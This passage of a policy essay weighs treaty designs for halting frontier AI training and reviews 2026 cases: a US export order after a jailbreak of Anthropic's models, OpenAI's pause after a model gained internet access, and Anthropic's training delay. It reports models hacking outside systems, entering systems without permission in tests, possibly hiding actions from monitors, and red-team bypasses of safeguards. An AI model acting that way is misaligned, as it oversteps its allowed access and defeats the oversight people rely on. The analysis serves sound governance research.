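But governments that want training to resume only have to wait. Under the sample wording, any seven of them can end the hold by withholding their votes, and they could spend the 30 days asking for more tests. A panel that expected this might order another hold on the same evidence, extending a power meant to be short. The sample wording therefore allows only one hold for each finding, but the drafters would have to add that a new finding needs new evidence.

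Scher and colleagues' draft also leaves unclear whether the United States or China could use its veto before the 30 days are over. If either could, it could end a hold on its own company's model on the first day. A treaty should explicitly rule this out.

### A duty to decide

Under the fourth link, governments keep the whole decision but must respond publicly to the finding. A government that accepts the finding but thinks the downsides of a halt are too great has to say so. Governments give up little by agreeing to this, so most might sign.

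Deadlines slip when nothing happens to those who miss them. The WTO's rules gave the Appellate Body at most 90 days for an appeal, and the United States also complained that it missed this limit. Parties can also agree to extend a deadline. A WTO panel circulated a report on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles on 28 July 2026. According to the WTO, members have put off considering it until 17 December at the request of both countries, 142 days after it was circulated instead of 60. This delay does little harm to anyone else, but if the United States and China agreed to postpone a vote on a dangerous model, everyone would bear the risk.

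A deadline has more force if missing it has a consequence. In the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a training run that needs approval may go ahead if the international agency has not replied within 30 days. However, the agency can extend the period any number of times, and a state that objects can only appeal to the agency's head or its council. The default favours training, but a halt treaty could reverse it so that training stops if the council fails to vote. This would combine a duty to decide with a presumptive halt.

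Ministers can also technically fulfil the duty without making a decision, for instance by voting to "continue examining the evidence". The treaty should count that as a vote against a halt. It should also require each government to state whether it disputes the finding, the value of a halt or both. Otherwise most governments would publish only a general statement about balancing innovation and safety.

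### Advice alone

In the weakest link between a finding and a halt, the panel reports and governments are free to decide how to respond. The International AI Safety Report already works this way, without a treaty. A panel that only reports comes under less pressure than one that can stop an industry, and it can start work immediately. Several years of published findings would show negotiators how often a proposed trigger would have stopped training, and whether for good reasons.

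Separating the assessment from the decision fails when governments ignore the finding and nobody has to explain why. EU fisheries ministers at least have to set catch limits every December, so people can compare the limits with the scientific advice. If the council responsible for an AI halt never has to vote, people have no decision to compare with the finding.

### What waiting costs

METR found that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If the trend continues, a delay of *d* days multiplies the time horizon by 2^(*d*/110), which gives a rough way to compare these deadlines.

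| Delay | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5% | 28 hours |
| 14 days | 9% | 29 hours |
| 30 days | 21% | 33 hours |
| 6 months | about threefold | 85 hours |
| 12 months | about tenfold | 270 hours |

The WTO normally limits a dispute that includes an appeal to 12 months, from the creation of the panel to the meeting that considers the report. The losing government may then get up to 15 more months to comply. An AI treaty can borrow the WTO's presumption, but it needs a faster timetable.

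These figures measure capability, not danger. A 21% longer time horizon does not make a model 21% more dangerous. Danger might barely change for months and then rise sharply when a model learns to do one particular thing, such as hiding its actions from the people who monitor it.

The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year towards the earlier rate of about threefold. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. At threefold a year, growth over a 30-day delay would be about 9% instead of 21%.

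On this measure, governments lose little by taking two weeks to decide but a great deal by taking six months. But this is an average, and individual training runs differ. If a run has five days left, a council with a 14-day deadline will vote on a model that already exists. Stopping its training would then achieve nothing. Scher and colleagues point out that authorities would have to control the model's use as well, which takes more intrusive measures. A hold is most valuable in cases like this, because it keeps the model unfinished while governments decide.

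### Comparing the designs

A stronger link makes a halt more likely once there is a finding, but fewer governments will accept it. A simple formula shows how these effects combine when the danger is real:

chance of a halt = chance that the treaty is in force × chance of a finding × chance of activation

Each chance assumes that the previous step has already happened. The numbers here are invented.

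| Design | Treaty in force | Finding | Activation | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert decision | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Government decision | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Presumptive halt | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.38 |

Letting experts decide works as well as letting governments decide, because states that refuse to join weaken the first as much as governments that refuse to act weaken the second. The presumptive halt works slightly better because both kinds of refusal weaken it only moderately.

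Suppose political pressure makes experts reluctant to issue a finding that binds governments, and their chance of issuing one falls to 0.5. The result for expert decision drops to 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.20, well below the others. A panel whose findings led to a presumptive halt would face some of the same pressure. If its chance of issuing a finding fell from 0.8 to 0.65, its result would be 0.31, and government decision would have the highest result.

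The chance of a finding affects the ranking only if it differs between designs. In the first comparison it does not, so participation and activation determine the ranking. If governments disliked a presumptive halt as much as an expert decision, and its chance of being in force was also 0.4, its result would fall to 0.26, the lowest of the three. If governments deciding for themselves activated a halt 60% of the time instead of 50%, that design would match the presumptive halt at 0.38. The histories of health emergencies, fishing quotas and the ozone layer are far too varied to distinguish 50% from 60%, so the formula can't establish which design is best. Negotiators can still use it to identify what they need to find out, above all how many states would refuse to join because of a presumption.

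The formula also covers only activation, but a halt works only if states enforce it. Governments would probably enforce a halt more willingly if they had voted for it than if it had been imposed on them. If the chance of enforcement were 0.9 for government decision, 0.8 for a presumptive halt and 0.7 for expert decision, the results would be 0.29, 0.31 and 0.22.

Adding a hold to the government design might improve it. Suppose the hold discouraged a few states from joining, leaving the treaty with a 0.7 chance of being in force, but raised the chance that ministers would vote for a halt to 0.6. The chance of a full halt would be 0.34, only slightly higher than before. But if the panel ordered a hold after every finding, there would also be a 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 chance that training stopped for at least 30 days.

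The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If the panel had a 10% chance of issuing a finding when there was no danger, and governments could not tell a false finding from a true one, the chance of a needless halt would be 4% under expert decision, 4% under government decision and about 5% under a presumptive halt.

### Lifting the halt

Drafters have given much less thought to ending a halt than to starting one. Scholefield and colleagues recommend no procedure for lifting a pause. Under both MIRI drafts, a paused run stays paused until the agency that stopped it considers it safe to proceed, and neither draft sets a deadline or a test for that decision.

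Older treaties offer little help. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None specifies conditions for ending the agreement because it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

A conditional halt could have a lower threshold for lifting than for starting, so that training does not stop and start with small, unimportant changes in the risk estimate. If a halt began when the panel put the risk above 3% and ended when the estimate fell below 3%, a move from 3.1% to 2.9% and back to 3.2% would trigger two halts in quick succession. Lifting the halt only when the estimate falls below 1%, for example, would prevent this. Thermostats have a gap between their two switching points for the same reason.

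The burden of proof may also have to shift to the developer once a halt begins. Before a halt, the panel has to show that there is a danger. If it still had to show this during the halt, a developer could hasten the end of the halt by giving testers less access. If the developer has to show that the danger has gone, it has a reason to open its files. It also knows more than anyone else about what it has changed.

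Passing the original test again would not be enough, because the company could train its model for that test. Finke describes a fixed misuse test that proved too easy. Zou and other researchers gave paid testers a limited time to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. Many succeeded in some cases, but none in all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A team that the developer did not choose should therefore design new tests before a halt ends, and the developer should not see them in advance.

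Nobody can yet prove that an advanced model is safe, so placing a strict burden of proof on developers could make a halt permanent. Scher and colleagues would accept a nearly permanent halt. Their possible conditions for ending restrictions include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, and an established consensus that its methods would work on systems far more capable than people. Those conditions suit a ban intended to last for decades, but few governments would accept them for a halt that began with one model's behaviour in a test.

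The burden could change again with time. Here is one possible clause:

"Training may resume when the review board estimates that the risk is below 1%. For the first 180 days, the developer must supply the evidence that the risk is this low. After that, the halt ends unless a majority of the council votes every 90 days to continue it."

Companies with no suspect model need a different rule. If the halt covers all frontier training, they cannot show that they have corrected a fault, because nobody found one in their models. They could resume earlier if their models pass the tests that the suspect model failed, along with some new ones. Governments could also raise the compute limit in steps, as Finke suggests for a treaty that caps compute, and halt training again if problems appeared.

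### Who certifies that training can resume

The panel that issued the finding knows the evidence best and could reassess it fastest. But its members may be reluctant to admit they were wrong, and they would be blamed if they cleared a model that later caused a disaster. They might also be tired of the pressure from a halt and want it to end. A separate review board, as in the invented case, would look at the evidence afresh. Members of the original panel could testify to the board and publish their own estimates, but not vote.

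Finke sees a problem with asking any expert council to decide whether AI development is safe in general. Some governments may care most about unemployment and others about losing control of AI, and the council may be more or less cautious than all of them. Governments would then see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty. He suggests giving experts narrower questions, such as whether researchers can explain a model's output from what happens inside it. A halt with a specific trigger already narrows the question somewhat, since the board has to judge only the risk that the panel found.

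Finke also considers conditions for ending a halt that need less expert judgment. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but it does not track the risk, and companies could spend the time preparing to restart. A year without serious AI incidents would be some evidence of safety, but the systems in use during the halt would be weaker than those that came after it. Anyone who wanted the halt to continue could also deliberately cause an incident. Finke thinks progress in safety research and in society's readiness would track the risk best, though there is little precedent for such a condition in earlier treaties.

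His own proposal would cap compute from the start, which postpones the problem. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it, which the parties would have to accept. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This gives experts time to learn what the conditions should be, but as worded, the agreement seems to lapse if the parties agree on nothing, so a state that wanted to resume training would only have to reject every proposal. Finke suggests that consent from only some of the parties could be enough, which would reduce this risk if the treaty named them in advance.

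A state can also end its own part in a halt by leaving the treaty. Finke recommends allowing this in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a state outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. He would require four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. A government that gave notice just to escape a 90-day halt would still be bound until the halt ended, but it could leave during a longer one. A council that renewed a halt every 90 days would therefore need to know who had given notice.

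## What the AI suspensions and pauses of 2026 show about who assesses and who decides

No treaty yet contains a clause of this kind. The nearest things to a halt so far are three American decisions from 2026. In June the US Commerce Department restricted two finished Anthropic models so tightly that the company withdrew them from all users, but the order did not limit training. The other two were companies' decisions about their own work: OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next one in November.

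### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any person. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. A *jailbreak* is a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards.

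Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any other country or to any foreign person, wherever they lived. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all of them. Its other models stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

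Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the export regulations let it inform a company that particular exports need a licence. Officials had often sent such "is-informed" letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter was also the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

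Export law was poorly suited to the danger. It controls which foreigners can get a technology, so the order did not bar an American hacker from using Fable 5. The order led to a general suspension only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. A company with better identity checks could have obeyed it and kept serving most of the American public. Drafters of a treaty should therefore give regulators a power suited to the danger, or regulators will have to use whatever law is available.

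### Two accounts of the bypass

The department published neither the order nor its reasons, so the government's account comes from officials' remarks and press reports. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called the Treasury Secretary and other officials to tell them the model had produced information usable in cyberattacks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw the model and that he had declined. On this account, officials received a serious warning from a credible source and stepped in after the company refused to act.

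Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours, and none had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

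By 30 June Anthropic had tested the Amazon findings further. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

That comparison matters because withdrawing a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but outsiders could repeat the test.

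The government's case could have rested on the risk of a broader jailbreak rather than on those particular flaws. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, a broader jailbreak would have given the public abilities that no other released model had. The UK institute was already making progress towards one. SiliconANGLE quotes Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, as writing on 9 June that the team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps. Nobody has established that American officials relied on this work, but anyone who knew of it could reasonably have feared that something worse than Amazon's jailbreak was close.

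The two sides were therefore partly answering different questions. Anthropic addressed what this jailbreak had revealed, which testers can measure, while officials may have been more concerned about what the next one would reveal, which has to be forecast. Neither answer determines how much risk justifies taking a product away from the hundreds of millions of people Anthropic said were using it.

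### Testing after the decision

If the Commerce Department's own AI safety institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed the Amazon report before the order, nobody has published the assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. His answer leaves open whether Lutnick consulted CAISI.

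CAISI tested the safeguards afterwards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined both the original version and an improved one and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that had alarmed its leaders. But CAISI was testing Anthropic's safeguards, so a report from CAISI itself would be stronger evidence.

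The Red Book committee would have allowed an agency to act first in an emergency, provided that it promptly submitted its assessment for independent review. The Commerce Department acted first but did not promptly submit an assessment for such review. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), an 18 June letter to Lutnick published by the Office of Representative Liccardo, described the order as a significant new use of export controls that raised important questions for the rest of the industry.

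Secrecy also made the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models. Just Security noted that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. Good evidence, if the government had it, might have answered that suspicion if published. Without it, the order looked like part of the earlier dispute, even if it was justified.

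Foreign governments had no say, although their citizens lost access too. According to SiliconANGLE, the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had been cut off overnight. A European Commission spokesman objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners. A treaty council would at least give those countries a vote.

### How the order ended

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a Commerce Department review of the national security concerns. The controls had lasted 18 days, which matches the dates in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Public access to Fable 5 began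 to return on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic had promised in exchange to look for security weaknesses itself, tell officials about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. The company also offered officials earlier access to important new models and a large amount of computing power for testing and research.

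Only some of this dealt with the jailbreak. Lutnick had not announced a test that Anthropic could pass to regain its licence-free status, so the two sides negotiated the terms while the models were unavailable. In such a negotiation, a government can ask for things that have little to do with the original danger, which is another reason to write the conditions for lifting a halt into the treaty.

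The timing is more encouraging for drafters. Anthropic compared the models and built a new safeguard, and government researchers tested it, all in 18 days, which would fit within the 30-day hold described earlier. But the problem was in the safeguards around a finished model. If a model had learned during training to deceive the people monitoring it, finding the cause could take much longer.

### When companies stop themselves

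OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

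A company can act quickly in such a case because its staff see the records first and can stop a run without convincing a court, a minister or a rival government. But OpenAI also judged for itself how serious the incident was and when it had done enough to resume.

Another episode at OpenAI shows the risk in that arrangement. Executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The people who assessed the danger were already separate from those with the authority to act, but this achieved little because the executives could ignore the warnings without telling anyone outside the company. The story came out on 29 September, during the pause, while Altman was presenting new products at a conference.

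On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay, although Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission during tests. Smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improved, and said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

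If AI time horizons double every 110 days, they grow by about 30% in six weeks. That figure probably overstates the effect of a six-week delay, since the company's other research continues and its rivals have not stopped. A planned delay also costs the company less than a sudden halt, because managers can move people and chips to other work in advance.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Under this conditional halt, one company sets the condition, judges whether it has been met and carries out the halt. Outside evaluators were already working inside Anthropic by then, but they could not require it to stop.

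| | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's pause | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Access to two released models | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Initial training of the next model |
| Who assessed | Amazon researchers reported the jailbreak. Anthropic and CAISI ran tests after the order. | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What was published | No evidence from the government before the order. Anthropic published its own findings. | An account of the incident and new controls, after training had resumed | An essay announcing the delay and its aims |
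| Who decided | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who could object | Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate. Members of Congress could ask questions. | Staff could object internally, but no outsider had a vote. | Staff could object internally, but no outsider had a vote. |
| What ended it | The department lifted the controls after new safeguards and promises. | OpenAI resumed training under tighter controls. | Anthropic plans to begin training in January at the earliest. |

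### A legal power to block releases

Anthropic's dispute with the government was about procedure as well as evidence. The company complied with the June order but repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, outlines such a process for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would have to test their models and publish the results, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review. The government could then block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with fines tied to the company's worldwide revenue.

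This is an assess-only design, and the evidence would be public. A company would know the standard in advance, whereas Anthropic did not know it in June. But Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak implies that Fable 5 would have met the standard it proposes, so officials may want a lower one. The power would cover only deployment, so it could not stop a training run or a model that became dangerous while only its developer was using it.

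*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, focuses on the missing assessment. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, and test them on other companies' models. They would judge how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, whether it works in long tasks as well as single questions, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could use it. The testers would give their findings to officials, who would choose a response, from a simple fix to removing public access.

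Anthropic is drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, the main factual dispute in June. Government testers could adopt the industry's criteria but should do the scoring themselves, since companies benefit when jailbreaks of their models look minor. Neither scale sets the score at which a model has to come off the market. As with the "unacceptable risk" trigger, somebody would still have to make that value judgment, possibly during a crisis.

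### From pacing to legislation

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, joint control of the pace of AI by companies and democratic governments, and coordination with China while export controls on AI technology remain in place. The second step does not specify who decides when the companies and governments disagree.

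His November essay gives legislation a larger role. He wants a law with at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI, which then makes further improvements. The last two elements go beyond Anthropic's June proposal because they would affect development as well as release. A speed limit would also need an agreed measure of speed, and METR and Anthropic have already shown how much judgment is involved in deciding whether progress has doubled.

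Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. States and courts could then stop a dangerous practice even if federal officials did not act, though a company might face conflicting rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low. He thinks a company that races to the front to set a good example also makes its rivals race faster.

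### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
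- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The Accord separates assessment from decision inside each company. That might have helped at OpenAI, where a board committee in direct contact with the safety staff could have heard the warnings that executives ignored. But directors of a company that stands to lose money from a halt still make the final judgment, and the Accord does not set a level of risk at which they must stop training.

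Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, although it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of American self-regulation.

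The signatories later agreed that by 31 December each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every December deadline before an outsider had reached a conclusion about any of its models.

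### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies the public writings of technology executives, objected to letting company leaders set the pace. He accepted that Amodei was probably sincere. But Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thought its proposals all benefited the company and would change whenever they got in its way. He argued that outside monitors need the force of government behind them. Without it, he expected them to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He also worried that evaluators paid much less than the people beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company.

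Karpf wrote before the Accord, but his criticism applies more to the Accord than to Amodei's November proposals, which would put much of the scheme into law. It also applies to Anthropic's training delay, which the company can shorten, extend or cancel at will. This is a problem even if Amodei's motives are good, since his successor might have different ones.

Giving government the power to compel companies is not a complete answer either. In June the Commerce Department had this power, which Karpf thinks outside monitors lack, and used it without publishing evidence. If a regulator could compel companies and keep its reasons secret, companies would no longer be judging themselves, but the public couldn't tell whether the regulator's decisions were justified.

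### What three cases can settle

No independent body published a finding before the decision to stop in any of the three cases. The cases therefore cannot show whether governments would have followed such a finding, or whether experts with binding power would have made better decisions. They do show that it is administratively possible for officials and companies to stop something important within days when they want to, but they provide little evidence about halts that the people in charge do not want.

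A drafter also cannot tell from three completed or announced stops how many others assessors recommended without success. Pauses that happen attract attention, but a warning that executives reject may stay private for years. The ignored warnings at OpenAI became public only because journalists learned of them.

All three were small compared with a treaty halt. Two lasted less than three weeks, and the third is due to last about six. Each affected a single company while its competitors carried on, and none required the United States and China to accept the same finding. No one can say how much harm they prevented. The June order may have prevented almost none if Anthropic was right about the Amazon jailbreak, but OpenAI's pause could have prevented a serious incident without leaving any evidence that it had.

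In all three cases, the people who decided also controlled the official explanation and when it appeared. In June, Anthropic could publish a rival account because it disagreed with the order and had its own evidence. When a company pauses its own training, there may be nobody with both the evidence and a reason to dispute its account. An independent right to publish would have improved all three cases without changing who made the decision.
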